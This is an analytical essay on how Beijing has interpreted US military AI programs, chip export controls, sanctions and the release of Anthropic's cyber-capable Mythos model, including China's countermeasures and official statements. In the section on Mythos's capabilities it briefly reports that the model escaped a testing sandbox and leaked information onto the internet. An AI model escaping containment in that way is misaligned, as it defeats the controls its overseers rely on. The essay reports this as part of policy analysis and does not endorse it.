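In October 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for the future of AI and a national plan for AI research. According to Zeng, many Chinese strategists took both documents as signs that Washington was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The plan calls for using AI in military command, war-gaming and defense equipment, and makes military-civil fusion one of its main tasks.

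Some foreign analysts noticed strong similarities between the Chinese plan and the American documents. If Chinese officials did borrow from them, they took American policy seriously, but possibly out of admiration rather than alarm.

China's interest in AI also predated all of these American reports. Kania lists a 2015 industrial plan that covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and a three-year AI plan from May 2016. The head of the Chinese search company Baidu had been lobbying for a national "China Brain" project since 2015. The May 2016 plan came only two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which leaves little time for the match to have inspired it. Foreign events may have made Chinese officials more ambitious, but those officials were building on existing policies.

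One article in Zeng's sample shows how easily Chinese authors could blur civilian and military policy. In a 2020 piece for the magazine *Military Digest*, Ji and Zhang list the White House's AI research plan among documents that the US military had released.

### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Project Maven involved a contract between a technology company and the Pentagon, which neither the Third Offset nor AlphaGo was. The project used AI to identify objects in drone video, and Google became one of its suppliers. The Department of Defense memo that created it, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), cites the need to stay ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

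Direct Chinese military commentary on Maven is hard to find, and the nearest thing to it is some shared vocabulary. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) notes that Chinese theorists often write of "algorithmic warfare", a phrase that former deputy defense secretary Robert Work also used and that appears in Maven's official name. In early 2019, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University introduced the "algorithm game", which *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) connects to the PLA's ideas about controlling a war. Similar wording is weak evidence of a reaction to Maven, since any writer on military AI would discuss algorithms.

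Civilian scholars in China have followed the wider American program. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化* (2024), an article on the growing role of AI in US military strategy, Liu and Li date the shift to 2017 and count Hagel's 2014 speech among its origins. They expect it to push other countries to make similar changes. Their examples of private technology in war include SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Clearview AI's facial recognition, both of which Ukraine used against Russia.

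Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's part in Maven, and several resigned, Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Executives then told staff on June 1, 2018, that Google would not renew its 18-month contract. The company would keep working on the project until March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported, and it had not promised to stay out of other military AI work.

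Web searches, mostly in Chinese, found no comment on the withdrawal from a PLA writer or a Chinese official, and no sign that it reassured anyone in Beijing. The German broadcaster DW (2018) reported the news in Chinese the next day and put the contract at about $10 million. A military comment could exist in CNKI or the archive of *PLA Daily*, so the searches don't prove that the PLA ignored the episode.

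Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon project in 2018 would have done little to reassure a careful Chinese analyst. The Pentagon kept the project, and Microsoft and Amazon reportedly took over Google's role, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. When Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that October, a commentator at GZERO Media saw an area where China might have an edge. A Chinese official who agreed would have seen an opportunity in Google's refusals, but not necessarily a sign that American intentions were friendlier.

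Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven became arguably the US military's most significant AI project. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. By May of that year, Google had signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon.

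## What has Beijing read into US chip controls, and how has it answered?

AlphaGo and the Third Offset gave Chinese strategists reasons to worry about the future, but chip controls hurt China immediately by stopping its companies from buying equipment they already relied on.

US chip controls can alarm Beijing both because they do harm and because they are evidence of what Washington wants. They do harm because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. But even a Chinese official who expected little harm might find the evidence of Washington's aims disturbing.

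The harm from the controls is hard to separate from China's other disadvantages. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee in April, said China's top models were several months or more behind America's and that its startups in particular lacked computing power. Chan blamed both the controls and a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China would probably trail in computing power even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

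The controls also harm China militarily, because American AI is more dangerous to China if China has nothing comparable to defend itself with. A control can therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the threat even if American technology stays the same.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said openly in September 2022 that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. The first sweeping controls followed three weeks later, and Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review credits Sullivan with laying the groundwork for them. An embargo against one weapons program can end when the program does, but China could satisfy this policy only by falling further behind.

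### Three years of controls and countermeasures

These were the main steps up to the truce of late 2025:

| Date | American step | Beijing's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Accuses Washington of abusing export controls to keep its technological hegemony, and complains to the World Trade Organization. In 2023, bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company, and requires permits to export gallium and germanium |
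| October 2023 | Extends the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Three days later, requires permits to export graphite |
| December 2024 | Restricts more chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need | The next day, bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Within a week, opens an antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China | Protests. Beijing had restricted seven rare earths earlier that month, in answer to American tariffs |
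| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discourages Chinese companies from buying the chip |
| September 2025 | Extends the Entity List to companies that are at least half owned by listed firms | In October, announces sweeping new permits for rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the September rule for a year | Suspends the October permits and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year |

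Beijing's answers to US controls became faster and harsher. Beijing took nine months to require permits for gallium and germanium, three days to do the same for graphite, and one day to ban sales of several minerals outright. This could reflect growing alarm or growing skill at retaliation. When the first US controls came out, China's export-control law had been in force for less than two years, and officials had little experience using it against the United States. By October 2025 they could threaten to stop car and electronics factories on several continents. The severity of a countermeasure may therefore show how much leverage Beijing had at the time rather than how worried it was.

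Timing is better evidence, since a ban that follows a new chip rule by one day is almost certainly a response to it. The Nvidia investigation formally concerned a company Nvidia had bought in 2020, but the regulator opened it a week after the December 2024 rule. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while American and Chinese trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. Beijing seems to have used the case partly as leverage in the trade talks.

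### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales again

Beijing's reaction to the H20 chip in the summer of 2025 was the first sign that it objected to more than the harm done by US controls, since otherwise it should have welcomed any loosening. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had just said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology, which gave any Chinese official who heard him a good reason to refuse the chips.

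The H200 was a bigger concession. Nvidia has newer chips, but Chinese companies do not yet make one that matches the H200, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and by May 2026 it had approved ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

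Beijing caused much of the delay. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that the government restricted purchases for months and then, that July, decided to let selected companies buy a limited number of Nvidia chips if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total could be fewer than 200,000. Officials also wanted companies to reserve the Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on Chinese ones.

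The first H200 deliveries under Beijing's case-by-case import licenses came in August. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to 100,000 of the chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

The reluctance to import H200s came from the government rather than from Chinese companies. By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing was reportedly willing to approve at most a third of them. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. They apparently wanted more, since a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland in late October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

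AsiaOne attributes this to concern about dependence on American technology. Looser controls don't address that concern, because Washington can still stop selling any chip it now sells. The offer was also weak evidence of goodwill, because Washington kept its best chips off limits, could withdraw permission at any time, and might have sold older chips either to improve relations or, as Lutnick said, to keep Chinese developers hooked.

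Alarm isn't the only possible explanation for Beijing's rationing of the H200. The analysts Feng quotes think Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up. A government that only wanted to protect its own industry would have rationed the H200 in much the same way, and Beijing very likely had both motives.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with one part of the capability view. If Chinese leaders expected an American company to reach AGI soon, and believed that the first to get there would win, they would presumably take every good chip on offer. Instead, they left 600,000 in storage. Either they do not expect that, or they fear dependence on the United States more than they fear falling behind over the next year or two.

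### The blacklist of June 2026

The Pentagon's 1260H list does far less commercial harm than a chip control, so Beijing's response to the list is better evidence of how it reacts to an accusation. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a new version of the list and then retracted it over concerns about diplomatic timing, according to Asia Times. On June 8, a few weeks after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Beijing, the Pentagon issued the list again, now with 188 companies. It had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD and reinstated the memory chipmakers YMTC and CXMT.

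According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), the Pentagon may not sign contracts with a listed company and, from June 30, 2027, may not buy anything such a company makes. Few of these companies did much business with the Pentagon, but American investors could take the listing as a warning of further restrictions.

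Washington cited military-civil fusion as its grounds. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* had reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the PLA customer data and information about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba denied it. WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services firm, sued to get off the list on June 11, and Alibaba did the same on June 23.

On June 13, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with a Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms (CNA, *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms*, 2026). On June 22, the ministry banned anyone from supplying ten American companies with dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from China. Within minutes, according to Trivium China (2026), the finance ministry barred Chinese government buyers from buying products from 46 American entities.

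A commerce ministry spokesperson called the ten companies "US military-related entities" and presented the ban as a response to Washington's "malicious" additions, according to the Henan provincial government's *China bans dual-use item sales to 10 US companies* (2026). The ten included drone makers such as Red Cat and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Washington is counting on both producers to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths, and the Pentagon agreed in 2025 to become MP Materials' largest shareholder. Beijing could therefore call MP Materials military-related with some justification while also targeting a commercial rival.

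Both producers said they had already cut off most supplies from China, which made the curbs "mostly symbolic" (Treasury & Risk, 2026), although they ended a lull of several months in such measures. The 46 entities were defense contractors and their affiliates, including parts of Lockheed Martin and Boeing, and China had already blacklisted several of them over arms sales to Taiwan. Arnold & Porter point out that the Pentagon had listed consumer technology and biotech companies, but that Beijing responded mainly in defense, where there was little trade left to stop. They suspect that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

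On June 4, a commerce ministry spokesperson criticized new American efforts to close loopholes in the chip rules. The spokesperson urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices" but made no threats, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). By contrast, Beijing imposed sanctions over the blacklist, even though the blacklist probably harmed China less than tighter chip rules would.

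An official accusation of serving the PLA may have offended Beijing more than a technical change in export rules did. Beijing may also have found it easier to answer a blacklist with another blacklist than to find a suitable reply to the rule change. In any case, its own sanctions are weak evidence of alarm because they did China little harm.

The episode is only indirectly relevant to American defense contracts, because Beijing was objecting to what Washington said about Chinese companies. But it shows that Chinese officials will treat an American company's military connections as grounds for punishing it. The published accounts mention one company that builds AI for the military, Shield AI, and no frontier labs, although several labs had Pentagon contracts by then.

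### Sanctions on Chinese AI companies

In the summer of 2026 the dispute spread from chips to models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and threatened sanctions. In a reply translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

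In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry".

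The October 19 sanctions concerned a different offense. A jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing Google's AI trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the targets as Ding's startup, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus, and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. MiraclePlus had given the startup its seed money, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Around the same time, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies.

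The commerce ministry answered both measures on October 20. In a statement reprinted by Beijing Review, it accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, and credited the companies' progress to research and investment. It asked the United States to revoke the measures and make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, and said it would take "all necessary measures" but did not announce any.

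These steps were small, since the sanctions stemmed from one criminal case and Chinese AI companies had little business with American civilian agencies to lose. But the ministry made the same charge against them that it makes against chip rules, which suggests that it sees all these measures as one campaign to hold back Chinese AI. Neither government brought the American military into the dispute, which fits the capability view, although a commerce ministry would have had little reason to mention the military anyway.

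Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. On November 16, Washington issued a rule that requires a license to put advanced chips in a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. This threatened Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, which Beijing had encouraged by making companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

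A foreign ministry spokesperson called US chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further, saying that China will take countermeasures if Washington insists on going its own way, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

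Beijing could have responded by letting its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States return when a one-year suspension expired on November 27. On November 24 it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. The extension was only two months, so the ban could still return soon. But Beijing chose to protect the truce, a week after some of its angriest language of the year.

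### Did the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Chan thinks Beijing has worked harder to do without American chips, as one would expect if the controls frightened it. He credits two waves of American action with putting China's chip program into "high gear". In the first, the Trump administration moved to cut Huawei off from Taiwanese chip factories and keep the most advanced Dutch lithography machines out of China. The second was the controls of 2022 and 2023. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

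Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market. But Chinese firms would have gained share even if their chips had not improved, because Washington had banned Nvidia's best products and Beijing was discouraging purchases of the rest. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. China cannot buy the best lithography machines, so its factories print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises costs.

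The standard reply is that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers, one in the 1990s and the other in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. On this view, Beijing would eventually have rationed the H200 whatever Washington did.

The reply is right about the policy, but the policy had achieved little in AI chips. For years after the 2014 plan, Chinese companies kept buying almost all their AI chips from Nvidia because they could and the chips were better. The controls gave them a commercial reason to do what their government had long asked, since no company wants a supplier that a foreign official can cut off. I think the goal predates the controls, but much of the urgency came after them.

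*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tests whether software developers responded to four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Its premise is that developers who might lose access to foreign chips and services will turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. For each event, it counts forks on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to work on it.

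The study compares the weeks around each event with the week just before it. After the events, language-model projects gained an average of 0.143 extra forks (copies) a week from developers the study classes as Chinese, or about one for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 from developers it classes as American. The gap was widest around the chip controls. Chinese researchers also began publishing relatively more on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models.

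The study's method has weaknesses. It assigns forks to countries by time of day, counting every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's records normally use Greenwich time. If these do, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. Other events also fall inside the windows. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the controls of December 2024, which could by itself have caused a burst of forking. The week before the October 2022 controls was a national holiday in China, so activity would probably have risen afterwards anyway. A further comparison with projects unrelated to language models should correct for some of this, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include it.

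The study reports only an association, and it notes that both countries had policies favoring open-source AI before the controls tightened. Even a firm result would be about programmers, who can change their habits without instruction from Beijing. Chan's work on chip factories and five-year plans is better evidence of what the government thinks, and it suggests Beijing took the controls very seriously.

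### The military rationale

Washington has always justified the controls partly on military grounds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It announced the December 2024 rules as a limit on China's ability to make advanced chips "for Military Applications". A defender of the integration view can therefore object that Beijing's anger about the controls is partly anger about their stated military purpose.

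The objection has merit, because a Chinese planner who believes the American explanation will conclude that Washington regards China as a likely enemy and is trying to weaken it before fighting starts. In the threat model, this conclusion raises the probability of hostile use, just as a defense contract might.

Chinese ministries say publicly that they do not believe the military rationale for the controls. They complain of "overstretching" national security, treating the rationale as a pretext for holding back a competitor. Triolo, an American critic of the controls, also doubts the rationale, arguing in The Cairo Review that the companies behind China's most advanced models have few or no links to its military. The allegations against Alibaba, if true, would weaken that argument.

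The breadth of the controls makes the pretext theory easier to believe. They cover all of China, and since November 2026 they have reached data centers in Brazil that serve Chinese companies. But officials who sincerely feared the PLA and could not tell its suppliers from other firms would also impose broad controls. Kot's account of American export policy describes a shift toward broad controls for this reason.

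Beijing's alarm over chip controls does not fully support either view. It cannot all be a reaction to civilian technology, because Washington has told Beijing for four years that the controls are about war. Nor does it show that Beijing minds American labs working for the Pentagon, since the chip rules are concerned with China's military. But alarm over the controls and alarm over Pentagon contracts could reinforce each other. When a lab such as Anthropic lobbies for the controls and also sells to the Pentagon, a Chinese official can easily conclude that Washington wants military AI only for itself.

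Beijing distinguishes between military and civilian customers in its own export rules. Its December 2024 order banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and sales of any dual-use goods to the American military. Beijing has suspended the mineral ban twice, but the ban on military customers stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may simply have copied the distinction from American law, and it loses little by keeping the military ban.

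## How does Beijing read American frontier models?

Chip controls limit what Chinese companies can build, but a finished American model also worries Beijing because someone can use it against China. In the years after AlphaGo, Chinese strategists could only imagine such a model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to fit the description.

### What Mythos could do and who could use it

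A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do things like read private files or take over the computer. Skilled people can spend months finding a serious one and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos did both with little help. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese reactions, reports that the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source program for handling video. Mythos also escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, and leaked information onto the internet. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites an assessment in which Mythos's exploits worked on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time.

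Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained some of these abilities and that they had come with general improvements to the model. That supports the capability view, because a lab that sells only to civilians could build a cyber weapon without meaning to.

Some security specialists were less impressed by Mythos. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own tools beat the model in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

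Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by late March Anthropic was privately warning senior American officials about its Mythos model. The company then kept Mythos from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use a limited version for defensive security work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. More than 40 organizations received access in April.

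Anthropic invited only a short list of vetted partners to use the model, none of them Chinese companies. It did not officially offer its other Claude models in China either, but Chinese programmers used them anyway and were fans of its coding tool. Restricting access to vetted partners made such unofficial use much harder.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an analysis from Fudan University. *China claims to have developed AI 'cyber nuclear weapon'* (Titcomb, 2026) reports that American officials feared hackers could get past the safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew Mythos entirely. Later that month the Trump administration was still debating how to release the two models. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) saw an opening for cheaper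 Chinese models.

Any Chinese official could see from the June order that Washington can decide who uses a private company's model, although the order changed little for China in practice and also affected American allies. PLA writers had assumed since AlphaGo that private labs' abilities belonged to the state. The order gave them better grounds for that assumption than most defense contracts would, and it came while Anthropic was still in a dispute with the Pentagon.

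### April: esteem, then worry about unpatched systems

Chinese users sometimes call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls and warns about AI-enabled dictatorships. But ChinaTalk found "slightly-grudging esteem" in the Chinese tech media, and few writers who openly doubted Anthropic's claims about what its Mythos model could do. An op-ed in GeekPark, an outlet about startups, defended the decision to withhold the model. Some of this sympathy came from Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

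Other writers worried about business. Founder Park, which belongs to GeekPark, argued that a lab with a model like Mythos might earn more by keeping it and charging "protection money" than by selling it cheaply to anyone, as everyone since ChatGPT had assumed labs would do with their best models. It said companies with weaker models could then no longer train on the best model's outputs and would struggle to find out how it worked. Chinese labs had the most to lose, since many people expected them to catch up soon. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, had a milder interpretation. It noted that Anthropic planned to charge more for Mythos than for its previous top model, and saw the cautious release as partly a way to set the price.

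An anonymous Chinese security researcher told the outlet X.PIN that half the people working in internet security "should just jump into a river" if Anthropic's technical account was true, then called this an exaggeration. The researcher said the published flaws would not yet let anyone empty an Alipay account, but people with no training might soon be able to carry out attacks that had once taken experts months. The researcher expected trouble from thrill-seekers and criminals, and thought Anthropic was right to let large companies check their systems first.

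The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China were more worried about the United States. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, and Mythos had found many serious flaws in it. Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own and would stay open to attack in the meantime. The analysts also expected state-backed hackers and criminals to become harder to detect as such models spread.

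The warning is partly overstated. Repairs to open-source software are public, so a Chinese company can install the FFmpeg patch as soon as anyone else. But Glasswing's members may know about a flaw for weeks before the patch comes out, and attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Software that only Chinese organizations use is a bigger problem, because Glasswing's members have little reason to repair it and American spy agencies have a strong incentive to search it for flaws.

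By the end of April, Chinese security experts were moving from skepticism to concern, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). China relies heavily on network surveillance and on keeping sensitive computers off the internet, but the experts were not sure either would stop an attack by a model like Mythos.

### May to September: the government

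Officials' views took longer to come out, and the early accounts conflict. Before Trump and Xi met in May, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard from people in contact with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials played Mythos down as one more hacking tool, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it.

China's state-run press also objected to Anthropic's politics. On June 1, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of advising Washington on how to contain Chinese AI, a complaint that did not depend on the existence of Mythos. As evidence, the article cited Anthropic's advertisements for geopolitical analysts, with salaries of up to $295,000.

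At a conference in Beijing on June 24, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon." He complained that American organizations could use it to scan China's systems for flaws, while Chinese organizations could not even look at it. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou wanted a Chinese equivalent that would deter attacks as nuclear weapons do.

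Zhou also had a commercial interest in portraying Mythos as a dangerous American weapon. He announced that 360 had built a "Chinese version of Mythos" called Tulongfeng, which was weaker by itself but could supposedly match Mythos when combined with the company's other tools. The US government has blacklisted 360 since 2020 over alleged links to the Chinese military, which gives Zhou a further reason for hostility.

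In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were worried that the United States could turn Mythos and other American models against China, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. According to the report's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, Bloomberg's sources asked not to be identified because the subject was sensitive.

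According to a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, Beijing had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or any other American lab. Officials were preparing countermeasures, including sanctions and a place on China's own blacklist, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. So Beijing meant to retaliate for harm to Chinese companies, not to punish Anthropic for building Mythos. But punishing Anthropic would have achieved little anyway, because it does not operate in China, and Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on September 24.

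Anonymous sources may have leaked these worries on purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations article *At the Trump-Xi Summit, China Will Have the Upper Hand* argues that Beijing treats AI talks mainly as a chance to get more American technology. When the two governments held talks on AI safety in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Officials who wanted access to Mythos or some other concession would have had good reason to let an American news agency know about their fears a month before a summit.

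They probably did not invent the fears, though. Zhou and the IDC analysts had said similar things publicly months earlier, when no September summit was at stake. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that China also openly rebuked Anthropic and set out its terms for the AI talks at the end of August. In September the minister of state security named Mythos as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used it against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026).

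### Power, exclusion and American use

These reactions combine three fears: that the model is powerful, that China cannot have it, and that the US government might use it.

| Who and when | The model is powerful | China cannot have it | The US government might use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous security researcher, April | Yes, because it makes hacking easy | Approved of limited access | Worried about criminals instead |
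| Founder Park, April | Yes | Yes, because weaker labs could no longer learn from the best models | Worried about Anthropic's market power instead |
| IDC's analysts in China, April | Yes | Yes, their main complaint | Indirectly, in a warning about state-backed attacks |
| Zhou Hongyi, June | Yes, a "cyber nuclear weapon" | Yes | Partly, in a complaint about "US organisations" |
| Officials in Bloomberg's report, August | Yes | Yes | Yes |

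Everyone in the table assumed the model was powerful, but they disagreed about who would misuse it. Those closest to the government were the most worried about the United States. However, the earliest evidence all comes from outside the government, so officials may have feared American use in April without the press reporting it.

These fears would need different remedies. Chinese companies could use Mythos to repair their systems if Anthropic gave them access, but American agencies could still use the model to exploit any flaws that remained. If Washington somehow guaranteed that no agency would use Mythos, Chinese hospitals would still run software with flaws they didn't know about, and criminals might find them.

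In September, a few programmers in California announced that AI had helped them write a worm, a program that spreads by itself. They said it could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. The US government was not involved. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) describes the incident as one of the events that made Beijing take AI more seriously as a security risk. If private citizens can do this with models anyone can buy, Beijing has reason for alarm regardless of how much it trusts the Pentagon.

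The complaint about exclusion is similar to Beijing's complaint about chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China is concerned the United States may use "security" to restrict China's technological development. A Chinese official who thinks this way would see the choice of Glasswing participants and the chip rules as parts of one policy, even though Anthropic chose the participants and Washington wrote the rules.

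Beijing also had specific reasons to expect the US government to use frontier models. The National Security Agency was already testing Mythos in the spring, and the United States and China were both exploring how frontier models could help them attack, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). In November 2025, Anthropic had accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. If the accusation is true, some Chinese officials knew from experience what an American model could do for a spy agency.

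In the published accounts, none of these people cites a Pentagon contract as a reason to fear Mythos. The American model that worried Beijing most came from Anthropic, the lab on the worst terms with the Pentagon, and the US government had banned its own agencies from using the company's tools. This is strong evidence for the capability view. The National Security Agency's tests weaken that evidence somewhat, because the agency is part of the Defense Department. Beijing may care a great deal whether American agencies have a model, even if it cares very little whether they signed a contract for it.

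### Did a smaller gap lower the alarm?

If the American lead in AI models is what alarms Beijing, the alarm should have eased in the summer of 2026. In May the Council on Foreign Relations article put that lead at about eight months, and in June David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, put it at six to nine months. That month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-source model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivaled Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

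The Chinese companies 360 and Z.ai also claimed to have caught up in hacking, according to headlines from late June collected in Byoviral's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* (2026). These claims deserve some suspicion, since Z.ai's cofounder, Jie Tang, had said in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, which implies that it didn't have one yet. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that models trained on a rival's outputs can be like students who have learned to pass tests without understanding the subject.

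Even so, the overall gap had probably narrowed, but Beijing's alarm did not visibly fall. Bloomberg's report came a month after Kimi K3, and the state security minister's warning came a month after that. Because news reports lag behind events, officials may have been calmer in August than in May, but nothing in the published record suggests they were.

China could narrow the gap with American models and still become more exposed to software flaws that only the Americans know about, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose American models find 100 serious flaws a month in software that China uses, and Chinese models find the same flaws eight months later. At any given time, the Americans know of about 800 flaws that the Chinese do not. If the gap shrinks to four months but better models raise the rate to 300 flaws a month, that number rises to 1,200. The example ignores public patches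 and flaws that Chinese models find first.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A Chinese model as good as Mythos would let Beijing threaten American networks in return, as Zhou wanted, but it wouldn't repair an old server in a provincial power company. Jia Zijian, founder of Singapore-based Inspired AI, told AFP that this leaves each country vulnerable to the other.

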